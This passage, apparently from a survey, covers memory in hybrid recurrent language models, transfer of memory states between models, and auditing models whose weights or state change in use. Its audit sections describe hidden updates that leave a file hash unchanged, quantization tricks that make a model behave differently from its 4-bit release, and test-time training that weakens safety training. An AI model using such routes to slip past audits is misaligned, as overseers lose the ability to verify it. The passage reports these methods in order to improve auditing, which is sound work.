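The extreme perplexity for Qwen3.5 matches the reported loss of 12.50, since $e^{12.5}\approx268{,}337$. But the comparison with attention is unfair, because removing the recurrent layers takes out 18 of the model's 24 layers, along with their feed-forward networks, while removing attention takes out 6. Removing 18 random layers gave an even higher perplexity, about 1.7 million on average.

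Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five trials, but nearly all of that came from one trial that removed the model's first layer. The other four trials averaged 350, better than the 625 without attention. The number of layers removed and the loss of the first layer, a Gated DeltaNet layer, could therefore explain much of the gap in Qwen3.5.

Falcon-H1 gives a better comparison because the experimenters could switch off either the Mamba path or the attention path in every block and leave the feed-forward networks in place. Perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba and about threefold without attention. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test dropped to roughly chance in both cases.

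These ablations show that the models depend on both components, and that ordinary text prediction in Falcon-H1 depends more on the recurrent one. They don't test the division between facts and manner, because a removed layer is also missing while the model reads the question and writes the answer. Split-prefill keeps every layer working and removes only information carried over from the context.

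### Moving states between models

Researchers have also moved saved memories from one model to another, mainly so a larger model can take over a conversation without rereading it. These experiments also show how much each kind of memory contributes to ordinary text prediction.

In *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens of a book, and Qwen3.5-9B then predicted the next 64 tokens using the smaller model's memories. The two models have recurrent states of the same shape, so Villani could copy the state directly, but used a fitted linear map to transfer the cache.

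| What the 9B model received | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.246 |
| Translated cache | 3.115 |
| Translated cache and translated recurrent state | 2.368 |
| Translated cache and copied recurrent state | 2.291 |
| Both, translated, from a different book | 3.316 |
| Its own memories from reading the text | 2.161 |

The translated cache alone gave 12% of the benefit of reading the text, and adding the copied recurrent state raised this to 88%. Adding state from the wrong book was slightly worse than adding none, so the benefit depends on the state coming from the same text. The recurrent state evidently carries more than a language or a persona, since it helps the model continue a specific book.

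Copying the state directly also worked better than translating it with a learned map. The larger model can apparently use much of what the smaller one wrote without translation, even though their slow weights differ. But the result doesn't separate the effects of the memory matrices and the convolution inputs, because Villani copied them together. The cache-only condition has the same weakness as in split-prefill, because the model gets a cache without the state that normally accompanies it.

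Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, moved memories from the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models to Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's recurrent state has a different shape, so the transfer needs a learned map. On five benchmarks, the larger model kept on average 89.88% of its own score with memories from the 4B model and 94.11% with memories from the 9B model.

The 4B model by itself reaches 87.7% of the large model's scores, which makes these figures less impressive. The second figure also deserves less weight than the first, because the 9B results may come from a smaller sample. The paper describes a full test set of 1,172 questions for one benchmark, but no number of correct answers out of 1,172 gives the reported 63.54%, whereas 122 out of 192 does.

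A separate test on 18 documents says more about the memories themselves. Cai and colleagues moved memories from the 4B model to the 27B model, then replaced one part at a time with what the 27B model would have stored itself. They measured how far its predictions were from normal, where 0 means identical:

| Part replaced with the model's own | Difference from normal predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.593 |
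| Convolution inputs | 0.618 |
| Attention cache | 0.335 |
| Recurrent matrices | 0.101 |
| Cache and recurrent matrices | 0.017 |

Correcting the recurrent matrices helped most. Unlike Villani's comparison, this one treats the matrices separately from the convolution inputs. But replacing a part helps more both when the model relies on it heavily and when the translation of that part was poor, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

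Numerical similarity was a poor guide to whether a transferred state works, so an inspector can't assume that states with similar values will have similar effects. In another test, an adjusted map reduced the relative error in the recurrent matrices from 1.007 to 0.284, but the model's predictions moved slightly further from normal, from 0.648 to 0.691.

A transfer between two generations of Qwen models gives some independent evidence about the manner of answering. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* reports that Qwen3.5-27B begins 32% of its answers in a question-answering test with a space, while Qwen3.8-27B never does. When Qwen3.8 received a copy of Qwen3.5's recurrent state along with a translated cache, it began 28% of its answers with a space. A fitted correction to the state eliminated these leading spaces.

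In the other direction, Qwen3.5 refused to repeat an access code in 6 of 100 tests after receiving a corrected state from Qwen3.8. It never refused when it read the text itself, and Qwen3.8 refused twice. A plain copy of the state caused no refusals, so the correction may have introduced or strengthened this behaviour. The evidence covers only two behaviours in one pair of models, but neither would have shown up in accuracy scores or the average difference in predictions.

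### What recalled text leaves out

One way to inspect a model's memory is to have it repeat as much of the earlier text as it can. In these hybrids, that would mostly test the KV cache. With the cache alone, Qwen3.5-9B could correctly report that it had to answer in French and then answer in English, so an inspector could not rely on the report to predict the language of the response.

The gap between reporting and acting extends beyond language. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a file-management task in which it must not move or delete locked files. When the prompt included a correct table of the locks and the model answered without written reasoning, it reported which files were locked almost perfectly. Yet 20 of its 128 attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

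Activation patching suggested why the model's answer about a lock can differ from its action. The answer depended mostly on activations at the question, while the action depended more on activations from the earlier history. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't separate the cache from the recurrent state, so their result doesn't show that the recurrent state caused the difference.

An inspector who wants to know how a hybrid model will respond therefore has to run it with its own recurrent state in place. Loading only the cache, or using software that drops the state without warning, could change how the model answers while leaving its recall almost intact.

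## Auditing a model whose weights or state change in use

An inspector can run a model with its own state in place only if someone has saved that state, and a deployed model may be in a different state for every user. Even so, there is a strong argument that neural memories need no new kind of audit. Call the slow weights $\theta$, the starting memory $W_0$ and the update rule $U_\theta$. The memory after the first token is $U_\theta(W_0,x_1)$, and each later memory depends only on the one before it and the next token. The next-token probabilities are therefore

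$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=F_{\theta,W_0}(x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where the function $F$ never changes. A transformer fits the same description, with the KV cache in place of the memory. It also responds differently after reading different texts, which researchers call in-context learning, and nobody treats it as a new model after every token. On this view, the changing weights are only a way of computing a fixed function, and an auditor can test that function like any other, by supplying inputs and checking outputs.

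### Where the fixed-function argument holds

If the memory starts from the same value for every sequence, a test result for a given input applies to everyone who sends that input. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes resetting the weights after each request as standard practice in test-time training.

An auditor has to test the model with its memory updates switched on, as they are in use. Freezing the updates in TTT-Linear raised perplexity more than fourfold, so a frozen model behaves differently from the one people use. The test inputs also have to be long enough, because the damage from self-training in TTT-E2E appeared only in long streams. Long inputs are a problem for testing transformers too, so this difficulty isn't specific to models that update during inference.

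### Where it stops being useful

If the software keeps the state between sessions, the input to $F$ is everything the model has read since the last reset. An auditor who sends a question to a freshly started model learns only how it responds to that question, while a returning user's answer also depends on months of earlier text. Two users can send the same question and get different answers, and nobody can reproduce either answer from the question alone.

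The text a model read earlier may be gone, since a fixed-size memory lets the software delete text after the model has read it. The auditor can then test the model starting from its saved state. This shows how the model behaves now, but not which document made it behave that way. Current decoding methods recover only part of what a state contains.

Lasting consolidation changes $\theta$ itself, and in Sleep the result also depends on generated texts and random choices. If these are counted as inputs too, the function stays fixed by definition, but that no longer gives any reason to think last month's test results apply today.

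### In-Cell Learning: new knowledge with an unchanged file

Auditors often identify a model by its file, for example by computing a hash (a short code that changes if the file does). But *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn many new facts without any change to its released file, so an unchanged file doesn't guarantee that the model in use is unchanged. Each update is a training run that an operator starts on a chosen set of facts; the model doesn't update itself as it reads.

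Many released models store each weight as a 4-bit code, which selects one of 16 levels, and a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose that the levels near one weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the file stores 0.2. Every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, and this interval is the weight's cell. In-Cell Learning moves the weight only inside its cell. A safety margin of 1% of the cell's width at each end leaves 0.049 of room on either side. If training moves the weight to 0.224, the model computes with 0.224, but rounding still gives the stored code. (The real levels are usually spaced unevenly, so the room differs between weights.)

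The served weights are

$$W=\hat W+M\odot\tanh(s\,BA^{\top}),$$

where $\hat W$ contains the stored values, $M$ the room around each one, and $s$ is a fixed number. Training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no training step can push a weight out of its cell. The operator distributes $A$ and $B$ as a separate file, which takes 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models of about 30 billion parameters.

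After updating, published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models recalled 83 to 99% of a set of real facts and answered 78 to 88% of the questions about obscure subjects that the released model had got wrong. After six successive updates, an 8-billion-parameter model still recalled each earlier set of facts at 92.8% or more of its original level in both runs. This depended on mixing earlier training material into each new update. In a smaller model, recall of the first set after five more updates fell to 19.3% of its original level without this mixing and 84.8% with it.

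The model also became worse at learning. Recall of a newly taught set fell from 76% at the start of the sequence to 38% at the end in one run, and from 82% to 45% in the other. One cause is that each update uses up some of the remaining room, leaving about 78 to 85% of it in the smaller model. At 80% per update, about a quarter would remain after six.

Operators can restore the room by rounding the current weights to a new set of codes, which produces a new file. These renewals changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. The five renewals measured on four standard benchmarks all lowered average accuracy, by a mean of 0.8 points.

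Liu, Lu and colleagues make their case in a chain of eight claims. They leave open the last claim, that operators can repeat this cycle without limit. In one sequence of nine renewals, the scales grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off. They ran most of the experiments only once, and all of the experiments taught facts rather than skills.

### What a check of the file certifies

A matching hash shows that the released file is intact, but not what the server adds to it before running the model.

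Checking the served weights is more informative. The inspector rounds each weight to a code and compares it with the stored code. The rounding has to use the scales in the released file. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7, which sets the spacing between levels at 0.1. An update then moves that weight to 0.66 and another from 0.2 to 0.245. With the original spacing, both still round to their stored codes. But a program that recalculates the spacing from the new largest weight gets about 0.094, and 0.245 then rounds to the third level instead of the second.

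Storing the base values in too few bits can also cause false alarms. After one update to the 8-billion-parameter model, 37,443 of its 6.9 billion weights failed the check when the program stored the base values in 16 bits, but none failed when it stored them in 32 bits.

A successful check shows that every weight is in its cell, but this does little to limit the model's behaviour. When Liu, Lu and colleagues clipped an update whose training had gone out of control to the cells, every weight passed, yet the model's perplexity was about 2.1 million. In a normal sequence of updates, the first lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by 8.2 points while the file stayed the same. They therefore claim only that the original model can be recovered and that the update is limited and removable. They say that results for the released model don't carry over to the updated one.

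Other researchers have used the same intervals to make a full-precision model behave differently from its 4-bit version. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that an audit would expose a hidden update, because teaching a model a set of facts changed its HellaSwag score by seven points. That may be true of large updates, but smaller ones can do considerable damage without changing an average score much. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical or legal questions and tested them on other subjects. Average accuracy on those subjects changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7 to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

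### What an audit has to record

Models without a memory module also change after an audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and access route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four fifths as large as before. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

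With a neural memory, the version record has to identify the state as well as the model. A new audit after every change is impossible if the state changes at every token, so operators would need another trigger, such as a consolidation. Between audits, an inspector can use replay to recompute the memory behind a particular answer, provided that the record includes the following:

| Record | Why replay needs it |
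|---|---|
| Starting state | The memory may have come from an earlier session |
| All inputs, including the model's own output | Generated tokens also write to the memory |
| Software version and number formats | Approximations and rounding change what the model stores |
| Chunk boundaries | In TTT layers and Titans, the same text in different chunks gives a different memory |
| Random seeds | Some methods, such as Sleep, make random choices that affect the weights |

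The recorded inputs should include tool results and hidden instructions, because the model reads those too. If the record contains every generated token, replay doesn't need the seed used to sample those tokens, only the seeds for other random choices that affect memory writes.

Storage costs depend mainly on how often the operator saves the state. These are the costs for a 50 MB state, the size in the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, over 100,000 tokens:

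| What the operator saves | Storage | How to recover the memory at any token |
|---|---|---|
| The state after every token | 5 TB | Load it |
| The state after every 1,000 tokens, and the text | 5 GB | Load the nearest earlier state and replay up to 999 tokens |
| The text alone | under 1 MB | Replay up to 100,000 tokens |

The last row assumes four bytes per token, or 400 KB in total, and a starting state that is zero or already in the model file. A log of keys and gates would be a poor alternative, since replay regenerates the same information from the text. Ramesh's log for Kimi Linear, a larger model, would also take about 49 GB at this length.

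Saving the state every 1,000 tokens seems a reasonable compromise for this model, since it limits both the storage and the computation needed for a replay. Larger memories need much more storage. The biggest sparse memory described earlier has nearly 8 billion numbers, so 100 copies at 16 bits per number would take about 1.6 TB.

Saving the text takes little storage, but it means keeping private material that the memory was supposed to make unnecessary to keep. If the operator deletes the text at a user's request, replay is no longer possible, but the state may still contain traces of the text that a probe can detect.

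### Why replay may not match

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In bfloat16, the representable numbers just above 256 are 258, 260 and so on. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258.

A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it processes together. This can slightly change the results, and even a tiny difference can change which token comes next, after which the model continues a different text. Usama and Qadir regrouped the requests to an unchanged model and found that the substance of 11 to 21% of its open-ended chat responses changed. They didn't test neural memories, but a replay that generates its own output can diverge in the same way, and it would then also write different tokens to the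 memory.

Feeding the recorded output back in keeps the text the same, but small differences in the state remain. In Gated DeltaNet, decay and corrections shrink these differences, as they do rounding errors. In a nonlinear memory, each difference can also change the next gradient. Using the same hardware, software and request grouping makes an exact match more likely, but a random seed alone doesn't guarantee one. Two training runs by Liu, Lu and colleagues used the same seed and code on different graphics cards, and their recall differed by 2.9 points.

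An inspector therefore shouldn't reject a replay just because its hash differs from that of a saved state. Usama and Qadir's method for separating noise from real changes would also work here. They run the unchanged model under different request groupings and use how often its answers differ as a baseline. An inspector could replay one text several times under different groupings, then check whether the saved state differs from the replays more than the replays differ from one another. The inspector should compare the model's predictions as well as the numbers in the state.

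### Removing something from memory

Saved states also let an operator undo a write. Suppose a user pasted a false document at token 40,500. The operator can load the state saved at token 40,000, replay the 500 tokens before the document, skip the document and replay the rest. All the later saved states are then out of date. The model's replies after the document may also repeat its claims, and replaying them would write those claims back into memory. The operator has to remove or regenerate those replies, so the replayed conversation differs from the one that took place.

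An In-Cell Learning update is easier to discard because the original file is intact. Without the extra matrices, the server runs exactly the released model. But removing only the second of five updates doesn't exactly undo it, because training for the third started from the weights the second produced. To undo a Sleep consolidation, the operator needs a copy of the weights from before it.

### Limiting an update in advance

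Another approach is to restrict what an update can do, rather than inspect it afterwards. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding a region around the current weights where a model is certain to meet a requirement, such as making errors on no more than 10% of an earlier task. In practice, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. An algorithm enlarges the box while keeping an upper bound on the error below the allowed level. Any training method can then propose an update, and the program sets any weight that would fall outside the box to its nearest limit.

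The bound comes from test examples, so it needs a margin for chance. With $N$ examples and a permitted failure probability $\beta$, the upper bound on the error for those examples may be at most

$$\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

to guarantee a true error of at most $\delta$. For 1,000 examples and $\beta=0.05$, the margin is about 3.9 points, so a 10% guarantee needs a bound of 6.1% or less.

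The program computes the bound by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. These ranges tend to become too wide. If a hidden value lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and a later layer subtracts it from itself, the answer is 0, but the program treats the two copies as independent and returns a range from −0.4 to 0.4. These errors grow with depth, so the method may leave early layers almost no freedom to change. The experiments used small image classifiers, a larger one in which later updates changed only the final layer, and text classifiers built on language-model embeddings. A program could in principle confine fast weights in the same way after every write, but useful bounds would be much harder to obtain for a large language model.

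In-Cell Learning also keeps its weights within limits, but the number format determines those limits, and there is no proof of how the model behaves within them. An attempt to predict the change in behaviour from the size of the allowed range underestimated it by a factor of up to 383.

Usama and Qadir limit which inputs an update may affect rather than which weights it may change. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of a rule that defines those inputs. Afterwards, the old and new models run on the same traffic, and any changed decision on other inputs counts as leakage, even if it is an improvement. The comparison does not require knowing the correct answers.

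Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that leakage is at most 5%. If no decision changes, a fixed-size test needs 59 examples. Usama and Qadir's test needs 158, but the developer can check the result after every example and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee.

With ordinary updates meant to add knowledge of a field or a new policy, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. Training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on other prompts reduced leakage outside that region enough for many updates to pass at 5% on multiple-choice and similar decisions. No update passed on open-ended chat.

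The method would suit a consolidation step, because an auditor can ask the model the same questions before and after the step and compare the answers. It doesn't suit token-by-token writing, because nobody can declare a region before each write.

### Governance and the EU AI Act

Many safety rules depend on tests before release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that continual learning could weaken this approach. A model that was safe when tested might become unsafe because malicious users feed it harmful data, or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. Antonelli and colleagues found that updating a model's weights at test time can weaken its safety training. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring models after release, but describe continual learning as a future problem, since most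 current language models don't change in use. They also say that much will depend on how developers implement it.

The EU AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, and according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new one. Changes through continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and says that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

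Neither provision specifies whether a memory that resets after each conversation counts as continued learning. On the fixed-function view, it doesn't, because the system starts each conversation exactly as it was when assessed. The case for applying the rule is stronger for a memory that persists between sessions, and strongest for consolidation. An unchanged file wouldn't be enough to decide whether the rule applies to In-Cell Learning, because the rule concerns changes to the system and its performance. Liu, Lu and colleagues don't claim that their check satisfies any regulation.

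The rule also doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A statement that the memory will adapt to whatever users write would cover almost any change and give an auditor very little information. Usama and Qadir's method has the same weakness, because an update declared to affect all inputs can't leak outside the declared region. They therefore require developers to report what share of the traffic that region covers. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

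The high-risk obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

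Assessing each system alone can still miss some effects of learning. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and another system uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff after the operation. The provider retrains the model under a plan declared in advance, so the model probably needs no new assessment. Its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the unchanged alert system was validated on the old estimates and may now perform worse.
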